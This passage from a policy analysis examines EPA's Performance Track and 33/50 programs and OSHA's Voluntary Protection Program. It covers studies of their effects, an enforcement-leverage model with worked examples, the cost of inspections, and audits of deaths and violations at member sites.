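In August 2008, before the program ended, EPA commissioned one more study of Performance Track, from the non-profit research organization RAND. Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010), in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, judged that the program's concepts, design and implementation had "mixed success". They recommended that EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programs, but make them tightly focused, have their main elements evaluated independently, and find new ways to check members' environmental performance.

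EPA asked RAND whether Performance Track's ideas were sound, how well they had been carried out, how the program had worked with other federal and state programs, and whether the approach had a future. Hassell and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to evaluate the program's environmental impact and that using it that way would be misleading. So neither critics nor defenders can cite it on whether membership made sites cleaner. EPA ran its flagship voluntary program for almost nine years without commissioning a study that could have shown how it affected pollution.

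### The evidence from 33/50

Researchers have studied 33/50 far more closely than either recognition program. Coglianese and Nash count at least seven studies of its origins and effects. It is also easier to study, because companies had to report releases of the targeted chemicals whether or not they joined, and had done so since before it began. Participants cut their releases by 49% and other companies by 30%, and the question is how much the program contributed to that gap.

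In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied firms in the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that participation had led to a significant fall in releases. They allowed for self-selection by modeling which firms joined.

Later researchers tried to separate the program's effect from other causes of falling emissions. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006), excluded the targeted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the law required companies to phase out whether or not they had joined. She found little or no reduction from the program in several industries. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), accounted for the trend in participants' releases before the program and concluded that the later fall continued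 it.

Either correction could in principle remove the whole gap, as two invented cases show. In the first, a participant and a non-participant each release 100 tons of the targeted chemicals in 1991. Ozone-depleting solvents make up 40 tons of the participant's releases and 18 tons of the non-participant's. By 1994 the law has brought the solvents down to zero at both companies, and each has cut its other chemicals by 15%:

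Participant: (100 − 40) × 0.85 = 51 tons

Non-participant: (100 − 18) × 0.85 = 70 tons

Suppose the program did nothing, and the participant used more of the chemicals that the law was about to eliminate. Releases could still have fallen by 49% at the participant and 30% at the non-participant, as they did in reality.

In the second case there are no banned solvents. The participant had been cutting its releases by 20% a year before 33/50 existed, perhaps because it had a new plant manager or worried about lawsuits, and it carries on at the same pace. The non-participant had been cutting by 11% a year and carries on too:

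Participant: 100 × 0.80³ = 51 tons

Non-participant: 100 × 0.89³ = 70 tons

The gap is again about 19 points, although the program again had no effect. Subtracting one company's change from the other's, as with Ash and Birch in the first section, would attribute the participant's head start to the program.

The later results mean that the 49% cut, and even the 19-point gap, are poor measures of the program's effect. But these studies do not prove that 33/50 achieved nothing. Some of the companies that EPA invited may have cut their releases without signing up, which would make the program look weaker than it was.

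### How to test VPP

An evaluator of VPP would face the same problems, with injuries in place of chemicals. The data are better than when Gallup did its survey. Since 2017 OSHA has collected yearly injury summaries electronically from larger workplaces and from many mid-sized ones in hazardous industries, and published them by site. An evaluator could match each new member with non-members of similar size in the same industry whose injury rates had followed a similar path for several years, but would also have to keep tracking members that later withdrew.

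Matching can't remove every difference between sites that volunteer and sites that don't. It might be fairer to compare sites that OSHA admitted quickly with equally qualified applicants that were still waiting, because the wait depends partly on regional staffing, which has little to do with how safe a site is. Both groups chose to apply, probably after a few years of good safety results, so self-selection and luck would affect them similarly.

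This test would still understate the program's benefits if sites fix their hazards before they apply. It would also measure the net effect of VPP's demands on a site and the loss of routine inspections, without separating the two. Some of its results might reflect better or worse record-keeping. Hospitalizations and amputations would be a useful check, because employers can't easily pass them off as first aid. But they are much rarer than ordinary recordable cases, so an evaluator would need hundreds of sites or many years of data to detect a moderate effect.

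## Does inspecting good firms less save resources or weaken deterrence?

OSHA probably saves little by inspecting VPP members less. It would rarely have visited most of them anyway, and its reviews of members take more staff time than the inspections they replace. Because those visits would have been rare, the exemption probably weakens deterrence only slightly at most sites. Environmental agencies inspect large plants far more often, so inspecting them less can save more resources but also do more harm.

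Economists also argue that an agency can get more compliance from the same number of inspections by watching some firms closely and largely leaving the rest alone.

### Harrington's two groups

By the 1980s it was a puzzle why so many firms obeyed environmental rules when agencies seldom inspected them and fines were small. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, explained it with a model in which the agency uses firms' records to sort them into a light group, which it inspects rarely, and a strict group, which it inspects often. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group gets a chance to move back. Firms in the strict group therefore have reason to comply both to avoid a fine and to get a chance to return to the light group.

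In a hypothetical example, an agency inspects 10% of the firms in its light group and 40% of those in its strict group each year. Complying costs a firm $10,000 a year. A violator caught in the strict group is fined $20,000, while one caught in the light group is only moved to the strict group. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group always returns to the light group. Firms count a cost next year as 90% of the same cost this year, so complying every year forever costs a total of $10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $100,000 in today's terms.

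Without the groups, a firm facing the strict rules every year would expect to pay 0.4 × 20 = 8 a year in fines. Complying would cost 10, so the firm would always violate.

Now suppose the groups exist, and the firm complies only while it is in the strict one. Let S be its total future cost when it starts in the strict group and L its total future cost when it starts in the light group:

L = 0.9 × (0.1 × S + 0.9 × L)

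S = 10 + 0.9 × (0.4 × L + 0.6 × S)

In the light group, the firm pays nothing this year and has a 10% chance of moving to the strict group next year. In the strict group, it pays 10 this year and has a 40% chance of moving to the light group next year. Solving the two equations gives S = 34.5 and L = 16.4. The table compares these values with the alternatives.

| What the firm does | Total cost, starting in the strict group | Total cost, starting in the light group |
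|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 100 | 100 |
| Never complies | 80 | 37.9 |
| Complies only in the strict group | 34.5 | 16.4 |

The firm now complies in the strict group, although the expected fine there is still only 8 a year. Economists call this leverage. It matters most where the law caps fines at a low level. If the fine were 9, less than the cost of complying, even yearly inspections would not by themselves make compliance worthwhile. With the two groups, violating forever would cost the firm 36 and complying would cost it 34.5, so it would still prefer to comply.

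### Why the reward works

The light group is attractive because the firm can violate there. If it had to comply in both groups, it would pay 100 in total, more than the 80 it would pay by staying in the strict group and violating forever, so no firm would work to get out of the strict group.

Of 1,000 such firms, about 200 are in the strict group in the long run and comply. The other 800 have good records but violate. The agency makes 160 inspections a year, half in each group. If it spread them evenly across all the firms, each firm would expect to pay 3.2 a year in fines and none would comply. The scheme therefore improves compliance, but four in five firms are still violating at any given time.

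The scheme also depends on demotion. If the agency stopped inspecting the light group, firms in the strict group would have even more reason to earn their way out, because the total cost of complying until they got out would fall from 34.5 to 21.7. But once out, they could violate forever without risk of being caught, and eventually all 1,000 firms would do so.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, worked out a scheme that needs fewer inspections. The agency moves firms into the strict group at random, without having to catch them in a violation, and lets them out only after a clean inspection. In the example, moving a random 10% of the light group each year would leave every firm's choices unchanged. The agency could drop its 80 inspections of the light group and get the same compliance with half as many inspections overall.

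These results come from a simple model in which every firm has the same compliance costs and the agency knows them. According to Harrington, when costs differ, firms with low costs always comply, firms with high costs never do, and those in between move in and out of compliance. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Raymond 1999) showed that the results do not necessarily hold when the agency is unsure of firms' costs.

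People also respond less sharply than the model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 Purdue University students choose in each round whether to pay to comply, with real money at stake. In the setting most like the example above, the model predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the light group and 63% in the strict group. They complied more often when compliance cost less and when a clean inspection was more likely to move them out of the strict group.

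Evidence from real firms is more limited. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of US pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation, as the model assumes. In another study, of Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

### How well VPP fits the model

VPP members form a lightly inspected group, and a site that loses its membership goes back on the routine inspection list. Beyond that, the resemblance is weak.

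In Harrington's model, the agency makes surprise inspections in the lightly inspected group and demotes violators. OSHA makes no unprompted inspections of VPP members, and its scheduled reviews normally don't lead to citations. A member can still be removed from the program after an accident, a complaint or a rise in its injury rates, but OSHA has rarely expelled sites.

VPP is stricter than the example above in one respect. Its members still face ordinary fines, while violators in the example's light group pay nothing.

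The strict group fits worst, because firms will work to leave it only if being in it is unpleasant, and an ordinary workplace has about a 1% chance of an OSHA inspection in a given year. At that rate, the expected fine in the example falls to 0.2 a year. Violating forever would cost 2 in total, less than a single year of compliance, so no firm would comply just to leave the group.

A firm that wants to get away with lax compliance has little reason to apply to VPP. It can stay out, save the 200 hours that the application takes, and probably not see an inspector for decades. Surveyed applicants to Performance Track ranked exemption from inspections last among eight benefits, which also suggests that firms don't join mainly to avoid inspectors. If members mostly comply for their own reasons, exempting them does little to weaken deterrence, but the exemption also can't be what makes them comply.

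Later versions of the model resemble the two programs more closely. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* groups firms by whether they have adopted cleaner technology as well as by their compliance records, and concludes that this would spread the technology and strengthen deterrence. VPP similarly requires a working management system, although a regulator can verify a new filter more easily than a good safety routine. In *Regulatory Dealing*, the agency tolerates violations in some areas to get more compliance in others. Project XL made such deals openly, waiving particular rules for plants that promised better results overall.

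### What an inspection does

The harm from skipping an inspection depends on how many injuries it would have prevented. Researchers can't measure this by comparing inspected sites with other sites, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, and injury rates at such sites usually fall afterwards anyway, through regression to the mean.

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of OSHA logs because inspectors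 often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after a visit.

They found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or survival. But the effect may depend on the size of the fine. Watson (2025) studied surprise OSHA inspections and found that high fines reduced employment and made closure more likely, while low fines did the opposite.

Levine (2012) presented the California results to Congress at a hearing on VPP. These results don't apply directly to VPP members, because the study covered single-site firms in high-hazard industries, with 34 employees on average. The study also did not measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never visit, which is the part of deterrence that a standing exemption removes.

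A later, larger federal study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), examined Site-Specific Targeting, a program OSHA ran from 1999 to 2014. The program listed the sites with the highest injury rates and picked some at random when a local office could not inspect them all. The study found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% drop. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the study's estimate that this reduction was worth about $125,000 to society, about 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

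The true effect may be smaller. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that the researchers' preplanned analysis found a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative because OSHA also inspected 24% of the comparison sites within three years. Even so, at the same value per injury, 0.8 fewer injuries would be worth about $42,000, or 12 times the average cost of $3,400.

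These results support the idea behind inspection relief, which is to send inspectors where they will do the most good. Inspections at the high-rate sites prevented 2.4 of about 27 injuries. The same percentage reduction at a site with a tenth as many injuries would prevent only 0.24, so moving one inspection from the safer site to the more dangerous one would prevent about two more injuries.

But OSHA can improve its targeting without exempting anyone. According to estimates quoted by Conversable Economist, it would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries if it had inspected the sites with the most injuries over the previous four years, instead of those with the highest rates in a single earlier year. Machine-learning predictions would have raised that only to 2.1 or 2.2 times. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that better targeting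 could mean up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

### Would OSHA have inspected members anyway?

VPP members were very unlikely to be on the Site-Specific Targeting list in the first place. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, a site in 2008 needed a DART rate of at least 11 to get on the main list by that measure, and at least 7 to get on the backup list. The average for private workplaces over the period was 2.3. A site whose rate is below its industry's average would come close to those cutoffs only in an exceptionally dangerous industry.

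Even sites on OSHA's inspection lists often went uninspected. Between 2001 and 2010, the agency assigned inspectors to 61% of the entries on its main lists and 13% of those on its backup lists.

The exemption matters more in two situations. First, OSHA runs emphasis programs that concentrate on a particular industry or hazard, as it did with nursing homes in 2002, and a member in a targeted industry could otherwise expect a visit even with a good record. Second, OSHA each year added to its list some sites that had reported very low injury rates, to check whether the figures were reliable. Such a check should reach a VPP member that reports suspiciously low injury rates.

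Inspectors who rely on injury rates will miss some dangerous workplaces. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes firms with inaccurate records, or with hazards that haven't yet caused serious harm, as "wolves" that OSHA fails to find.

### What VPP costs OSHA

OSHA's 2024 data include 1,056 federal VPP members. If they faced the same 1% yearly chance of inspection as other workplaces, they would receive about 10 inspections a year in total. According to Levine, about half of all inspections follow complaints or accidents, and VPP does not stop those, so the exemption would free about five inspections a year. Members are probably larger and in more hazardous industries than the average workplace, but even at 20 times the average inspection rate, the exemption would free only about 100 a year.

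VPP reviews take much more staff time than inspections. A first review takes three to five OSHA staff four days on site, according to GAO, or 12 to 20 staff-days. OSHA made fewer than 260 VPP visits in 2024. If each took 12 staff-days, they would have used about 3,100 staff-days, or about a year's work for 14 people. Inspectors averaged 36 inspections each in 2015, so 14 of them could have made about 500 in a year.

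On these assumptions, VPP would save staff time only if OSHA would otherwise have routinely inspected nearly half of VPP members every year. Volunteer reviewers reduce the work for OSHA staff, and repeat reviews may be shorter. But even at six staff-days per visit, the program would break even only if OSHA would otherwise have inspected about a quarter of members each year. The estimate leaves out the time that staff spend preparing for reviews, writing reports and reading members' annual self-evaluations.

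For fiscal 2008, the Department of Labor asked Congress for an extra $4.6 million and 13 staff positions for VPP. At $3,400 each, the same money would have paid for about 1,360 inspections, roughly enough to cover the 1,330 or so sites on the main targeting list to which OSHA assigned no inspector in an average year. Inspecting those sites might have prevented between 1,100 and 3,300 serious injuries over the following five years, depending on which estimate of the effect is right. The department justified the request by arguing that the money would eventually reduce workers' compensation costs by more than the amount spent, not by citing saved inspections.

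VPP is a small part of what OSHA spends on cooperation. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004) put spending on all voluntary programs and compliance assistance in fiscal 2003 at $126 million, compared with $254 million for enforcement. The $126 million included free consultations for small employers, training and outreach. For fiscal 2005, OSHA requested $71.4 million and 358 staff positions for the federal part of this work.

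EHS Today's *GAO Report Praises OSHA's Voluntary Programs* reports that enforcement fell from 63% of OSHA's budget in 1996 to 56% in 2003, while voluntary programs rose from 20% to 28%. Inspections still increased slightly, so the shift did not obviously crowd them out. But GAO found that OSHA had no rational way to decide how much to spend on enforcement and how much on voluntary programs. GAO also warned, according to ISHN's *Does OSHA's helping hand really help*, that expanding the voluntary programs might strain the agency's limited resources.

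If VPP doesn't free inspectors, OSHA has to justify it by its effect on safety at member sites and at the firms they influence. Members get more attention from OSHA than most workplaces. A planned visit every few years could well prevent more injuries than a very small chance of a surprise visit, but nobody has measured this.

### Inspection relief at EPA

Environmental inspectors visit large plants often enough for a reduction in inspections to matter. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) covers 1,257 facilities whose parent companies EPA had invited to join its 33/50 program. In a typical year between 1989 and 1995, state or federal inspectors checked about 30% of these facilities under the Clean Air Act, close to the 40% in Harrington's strict group above.

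EPA had promised that joining 33/50 would be "enforcement neutral", with no extra scrutiny for firms that stayed out and no relief for those that joined, but inspection records suggest it was not. The share of participants' facilities inspected at least once a year fell from 32.3% before the program to 30.2% during it, while the non-participants' share rose from 25.4% to 28.2%. After adjusting for size, industry, past pollution and other factors, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%.

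Firms may have expected this inspection relief. Companies with more inspections in 1989 and 1990 were more likely to join, and a recent enforcement action raised the estimated chance of joining by 12 percentage points. These companies behaved as if inspection relief mattered to them, while Performance Track's applicants said it mattered little.

The evidence is not conclusive. The average number of inspections per facility rose by the same amount in both groups, so the effect appears only in the share of facilities inspected or after the statistical adjustments. Inspectors may also have visited participants less for reasons the data don't capture, such as better relations with facility managers.

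Participants do not seem to have used the lighter scrutiny to pollute more. Innes and Sam estimated that joining 33/50 cut firms' releases of the targeted chemicals by more than 45% of the 1990 level, and that at least 70% of the reduction came in 1992, before inspections fell. But other studies found that 33/50 had little or no effect on pollution, which casts doubt on the size of the cut.

Performance Track could have saved more inspections per member than VPP. About half of its 547 members at closing held a major environmental permit. If inspectors would otherwise have visited 30% of those each year, the program could have saved about 80 inspections a year. That is more than EPA's own visits to members, which averaged fewer than 30 a year, although its paper checks also took staff time. Members had low priority for inspection but were not exempt, so inspectors could still have visited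 some of those 80.

Inspecting good plants less may increase pollution even if they obey the law. An EPA review of research found that monitoring and enforcement may significantly reduce emissions even in industries where compliance is usually high. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that a fine reduced water pollution violations at the fined plant and at others under the same regulator. Extra inspections had only a weak effect by comparison, which suggests that an agency can skip some visits to good plants as long as it keeps fining the violators it finds.

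An agency can also reward good conduct without reducing inspections. Under EPA's Audit Policy, firms that find, report and correct their own violations can get much smaller fines, but EPA does not promise them fewer inspections. Levine cites research showing that the policy improved compliance on average.

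## What happened when member sites had deaths, violations or rising pollution?

Until 2013, most VPP sites where a worker died stayed in the program, and OSHA often kept no record of why. EPA asked 82 Performance Track members to leave, but it kept some whose pollution was heavy or rising because its entry criteria did not cover heavy or rising pollution. The deaths do not show that VPP sites are more dangerous than other workplaces, but there is much stronger evidence that OSHA and EPA were slow to act on problems at member sites.

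### Thirty-two deaths at thirty sites

For its 2009 audit, GAO asked OSHA for a list of all VPP sites where someone had died on the job between January 2003 and August 2008. It identified 32 deaths at 30 sites. OSHA's manual told regional staff to review a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the program. The VPP files had no record of such a review for any of the 30 sites, so the auditors read the inspection files and asked the regional managers what they had done.

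| What OSHA's regions did after the death | Sites |
|---|---|
| Left the site in VPP until its next scheduled review | 17 |
| Put the site on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| Accepted the site's voluntary withdrawal | 5 |
| Had not yet reviewed the site, because inspectors were still investigating | 3 |

One of the 17 sites that stayed had three separate deaths in about five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations, seven of them serious, in connection with a death.

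GAO also found one site that the regional offices had left off OSHA's list. For *Model workplaces not always so safe* (2011), the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, spent eight months reviewing OSHA's records and counted at least 80 deaths at federally supervised VPP sites since 2000. Inspectors had found serious violations in at least 47 of those cases. At least 65% of the sites where a worker had died were still members in 2011. When OSHA found any violation after a death, the company ultimately paid about $8,000 on average.

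Even the count of 80 was a minimum. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) later reported that OSHA had no comparable list for the 21 states that ran their own versions of VPP.

### A fire at Tropicana

On October 10, 2005, a mechanic named Rob Hackley was cleaning sludge from equipment at Tropicana's juice plant in Bradenton, Florida. The company had given him an extremely flammable solvent. A spark from his electric wrench set off the vapors, and he suffered second- and third-degree burns over two-thirds of his body. A co-worker, Cliff Vanluven, put out the flames with his hands and was also badly hurt, but both men survived.

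OSHA's inspectors concluded that Tropicana could have prevented the fire by following basic rules. It should have assessed the risk, supplied tools that don't spark, checked for flammable vapor and ventilated the room. The inspectors cited the plant for a dozen violations, two of them willful, meaning that the employer knowingly broke the law or was plainly indifferent to it. Tropicana paid the full fine of $164,250 and corrected the problems.

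At the time, a willful violation barred a site from applying to VPP for three years, but OSHA had no rule requiring a member with one to leave. The regional administrator met Tropicana's executives and said they had convinced her of their commitment. Sixteen months after the fire, OSHA reapproved the plant as a Star site. In a scheduled review in 2009, OSHA found weaknesses in how the plant identified and controlled hazards and put the plant on conditional status. Tropicana told the Center that it had fixed the problems and that its plants were among the safest in the industry.

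The fire was the plant's second serious accident as a member. In November 2000, nine months after the plant first earned Star status, a trailer crushed a worker to death against a loading dock. OSHA issued no citations then, but sent the company five voluntary recommendations.

### Two deaths at Eastman Chemical

In 2003, hazardous waste that Mark Mitchell was transferring at Eastman Chemical's plant in Longview, Texas, leaked and caught fire, killing him. An OSHA investigator found that he could have survived in the protective suit that the chemical's supplier had recommended. OSHA proposed a $4,500 fine for a serious violation. It listed eight other problems in a letter but did not cite the company for them.

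A lawyer for Mitchell's family asked the Labor Department to uphold the citation and remove the plant from VPP. Instead, OSHA settled in June 2004. It reduced the severity of the violation and halved the fine to $2,250, and Eastman agreed to improve its hazard analyses and training. The next year OSHA reapproved the plant as a Star site. OSHA's reviewers wrote five sentences about the fire and did not believe a significant weakness in the plant's safety system had caused it.

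Scott Manning died after an accident at Eastman's main plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, which belonged to the state's version of VPP. In March 2004 he opened a valve on a heat exchanger, and hot acid and toxic gas sprayed into his face. Someone had reinstalled a part upside down during repairs, and Eastman had not run the leak test that its own policies required. The state's inspector found 27 violations and proposed fines of $76,000. Eastman contested them with a team of lawyers and experts, and the state settled for $50,000 and deleted about 80% of the violations. In October 2006 the state announced the plant's third Star award.

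The Center for Public Integrity found that six workers died at the two plants between 1998 and 2005, although not all the deaths were Eastman's fault. OSHA's database of VPP deaths listed only one of them. Officials in both places defended the plants' membership. Tennessee's VPP manager said that Eastman had corrected the problems and was "a good company".

Settlements like these also weakened the record of violations that reviewers later relied on. In 2008, a boiler explosion at International Paper's mill in Vicksburg, Mississippi, killed one worker and injured 22. OSHA found that the company had not acted on its own expert's advice and issued a willful citation, which it reduced to a serious one when the company agreed to stop contesting the case. Less than a year after that agreement, OSHA reapproved the mill as a Star site.

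### Accidents soon after approval

American Packaging's food-wrapper plant in Columbus, Wisconsin, received its Star flag in May 2009. Five months later, an explosion there killed a worker, Jeffrey Doxtater, and inspectors found 29 serious violations, including poor training and missing written procedures. OSHA proposed a $127,350 fine, which the company contested. Wisconsin Watch (2011) reported that the plant was still a member in July 2011.

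In June 2008, a review team praised the program for handling hazardous chemicals at Indspec Chemical's plant in Petrolia, Pennsylvania, and recommended the plant for Star status. The regional administrator agreed in September. In October the plant released a cloud of fuming sulfuric acid, and authorities evacuated nearby residents. Inspectors then judged the same chemical program incomplete and found 27 serious violations. OSHA, which had not yet announced the approval, quietly withdrew it.

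A former OSHA official complained to the Labor Department's inspector general that the Petrolia reviewers had missed "glaring violations". The department replied that the review had been thorough and that the accident arose from a process the plant seldom ran. In the Wisconsin case, the department said that a VPP evaluation is "not a comprehensive safety and health investigation". That is a fair description, since a few people do the evaluation in about four days, but it weakens the case for using the evaluation to replace routine inspections.

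The injury-rate test could not have caught these plants either. In *OSHA's Barab at VPPPA* (2015), Jordan Barab, then OSHA's deputy head, told the association of VPP members that plants with highly hazardous chemicals usually have low injury rates, and that those rates are a poor guide to whether a plant will prevent a catastrophe. A chemical plant may have few cuts and sprains for years while a pipe corrodes. OSHA was then looking for other measures for such sites.

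### Are member sites deadlier than others?

About 2,000 sites with roughly 885,000 workers will have some deaths in any decade, even if they are well managed. Neither GAO nor the Center compared the death rate at VPP sites with the rate elsewhere, but GAO's figures allow a rough estimate.

The federal program had 734 sites in 2003 and 1,543 at the end of 2008. The average VPP site, including those under state agencies, had 501 workers in 2003 and 408 in 2008. If federal sites were of average size, they employed about 370,000 people at the start of the period and 630,000 at the end, or about 500,000 on average. The 32 deaths occurred over 5.67 years:

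32 / (500,000 × 5.67) = 1.1 deaths per 100,000 workers a year

GAO reports more than 5,800 deaths from work injuries nationwide in 2007 and 112.5 million private-sector workers, or about 5 deaths per 100,000 workers. Even if OSHA's regions had missed half the deaths at member sites, the VPP rate would be less than half the national rate.

The comparison makes VPP look better than it should, however. The national figure includes deaths among government workers, who are missing from the 112.5 million, and among people in very dangerous jobs such as logging and fishing, which are rare in VPP. It also includes drivers who died on public roads, deaths that employers generally don't have to report to OSHA. Some of the 32 may have worked for contractors and so be missing from the count of workers, which would make VPP look worse. A fair test would compare members with similar plants in the same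 industries, which the estimate can't do. The estimate is still evidence against the idea that VPP sites are unusually deadly.

A single death also reveals little about a single site. At 1.1 deaths per 100,000 workers, a site with 400 workers would have one about every 230 years. Suppose that all member sites are this size and that 5% of them are ten times as dangerous as the rest. The chance that a site where one worker has died is one of the dangerous ones is:

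(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 34%

A second death at the same site raises the chance that the site is dangerous to 84%, because two deaths are about a hundred times as likely at a dangerous site as at an ordinary one. On these invented figures, OSHA would be wrong to assume after one death that a site is dangerous, but it would have good reason to investigate closely. After two, it should require strong evidence to keep the site in the program.

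A paper machine crushed a contract worker to death at Weyerhaeuser's paper mill in Valliant, Oklahoma, in May 1999. OSHA reapproved the mill as a Star site in May 2001. Less than two months later, a paper machine crushed another worker to death, and inspectors found the same violations as before. OSHA removed the mill from VPP in 2003.

OSHA issued willful citations to Bayer MaterialScience's plant in Baytown, Texas, over the cleanup of a chemical spill in 2000. The plant had an explosion in 2005, and a chemical release killed a worker there in 2006. OSHA reapproved the plant for VPP after the spill and again after the death. The plant withdrew at OSHA's request in 2007 after another explosion, and OSHA readmitted it the next year. An OSHA regional official said that no single inspection or review had pointed to a significant deficiency, but that together they showed an overall weakness.

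### Years above the average

High injury rates were more common than deaths. GAO found that in 2007, 12% of VPP sites had at least one of their two three-year rates above the industry average. One site had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. At a site with 145 workers, the median size in VPP, that rate would mean about 44 recorded cases in three years, compared with 10 or 11 at the industry average. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. A second site's rate was 7.5 points above its industry's average and had been above average in each of the previous four years, yet it remained a Star site.

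Four years later the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found high injury rates at 157 of 1,834 sites, or 9%. Of these, 108 had been above their industry averages on a three-year rate and 49 on a two-year rate. OSHA's policy required no action on the 49. OSHA put 75 of the 108 on two-year plans to reduce their rates, and 5 withdrew. For the other 28, OSHA had either recorded no action or admitted that it had not imposed the plan its manual required. In 22 of those cases the regional office disputed the national office's injury figures, and nobody had settled which were right.

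The auditors' most quoted finding was that a site could have above-average rates for up to six years and remain a member. OSHA measures the rate over three years (four for some small sites) and then allows two years for the reduction plan, so the maximum is six years for those small sites and five for the rest. Only a site that is above average throughout would reach the maximum.

Suppose an industry's average rate is 2.5 every year. A plant with rates of 1.5, 1.5 and 6.0 has a three-year rate of 3.0, so OSHA would act after a single bad year. A plant with a rate of 2.6 every year would get the full five years, though it is barely worse than average. Safety+Health's *Reviewing VPP* reports that David Michaels, then head of OSHA, defended the policy on similar grounds, saying that rates vary from year to year, especially at small businesses, and are only one of the things OSHA looks at.

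Michaels was right that an above-average rate does not prove that a site fails to protect its workers, and the auditors went too far in saying that all 157 sites did. Some of those sites had probably joined after a lucky spell and were returning to their usual rates. But OSHA had advertised its members as models of excellence, and the auditors noted that it never justified the length of the wait. OSHA also had no good answer about the 28 sites where it had not followed its own policy or could not show that it had.

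Discrepancies in OSHA's injury data made the problem worse. The auditors compared injury rates on the national list with those in the on-site review reports for 63 sites. At 38 of them, the rates differed by 50% or more. The auditors had not chosen these sites at random, so the share for the whole program could be higher or lower. OSHA also kept its records in at least 11 databases, which gave different membership totals. After corrections, 127 sites were at least six months overdue for a review. OSHA blamed a shortage of money, and federal budget cuts in 2013 had forced it to postpone some visits.

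### Seventy-nine sites with serious citations

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General also looked at what happened to 79 members that OSHA had cited for serious violations between October 2008 and September 2012. OSHA learned of these violations only after an accident, a complaint or a referral. The 79 were 4% of the membership, but the true share with serious violations could be much higher.

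| How OSHA followed up | Sites | Left VPP or were about to | Conditional status | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files or made phone calls | 38 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Visited, planned a visit, inspected or set conditions | 27 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Gave the auditors no details | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 79 | 22 | 2 | 55 |

About 70% of the cited sites kept their status. Sites that OSHA visited for a closer look were less likely to leave the program. The visits may have reassured OSHA, or OSHA may not have visited sites that were already leaving.

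A citation doesn't always justify removing a site from the program, because a serious violation may be an isolated fault that the site fixes in a day. But OSHA did not analyze why these sites' safety systems had failed, or whether its own reviews should have caught the weakness. The auditors thought OSHA had missed a chance to improve the program.

The number of terminations understates how many sites left under pressure. OSHA usually invited a site to withdraw first, as it did with Bayer, so some of the 979 withdrawals it counted as voluntary up to 2013 may have been made to avoid expulsion. Outsiders can't distinguish these from withdrawals by plants whose managers were tired of the paperwork.

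### "Inactive pending inspection"

OSHA responded to GAO in August 2009 by requiring regional offices to document what they did after a serious accident. After the press investigation it set up a task force, and in May 2013 it issued a much stricter policy, known as Memorandum 7. The Center for Public Integrity's *OSHA strengthens rules for ‘model workplace’ program* (2013) describes it as a break with the agency's earlier case-by-case approach. It worked as follows:

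1. After a death, OSHA changed the site's status to "Inactive Pending Fatality/Catastrophe Inspection". The site was not supposed to fly the flag while inspectors investigated.
2. If OSHA judged the death work-related, it sent the site a notice that it intended to terminate its membership. A willful violation, or a place in OSHA's program for severe violators, led to the same notice even if nobody had died.
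3. The site could appeal to the head of OSHA and explain why it should stay.
4. It could also withdraw. A site that withdrew could reapply after one year, but a site that OSHA terminated had to wait three.

Before 2013, a site kept its membership unless a regional administrator decided otherwise, but under the new policy it lost its membership unless it could persuade the head of OSHA to let it stay. Barab, who took part in almost every decision, later wrote that most sites lost their membership. OSHA kept a few, for example where the employer had no control over a contractor's actions. The first case under the policy was an Albemarle chemical plant in Magnolia, Arkansas, where a contract worker fell to his death in June 2013.

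OSHA loosened the policy on May 30, 2018. Under its *Further Improvements to VPP* (2018), a willful violation or a listing as a severe violator no longer triggers a notice by itself. Regional administrators can also decide, after meeting the site's managers, that termination is not warranted, and need only email the national office to say so. OSHA tightened one rule, so a site that fails to report a death, hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye on time now also becomes inactive.

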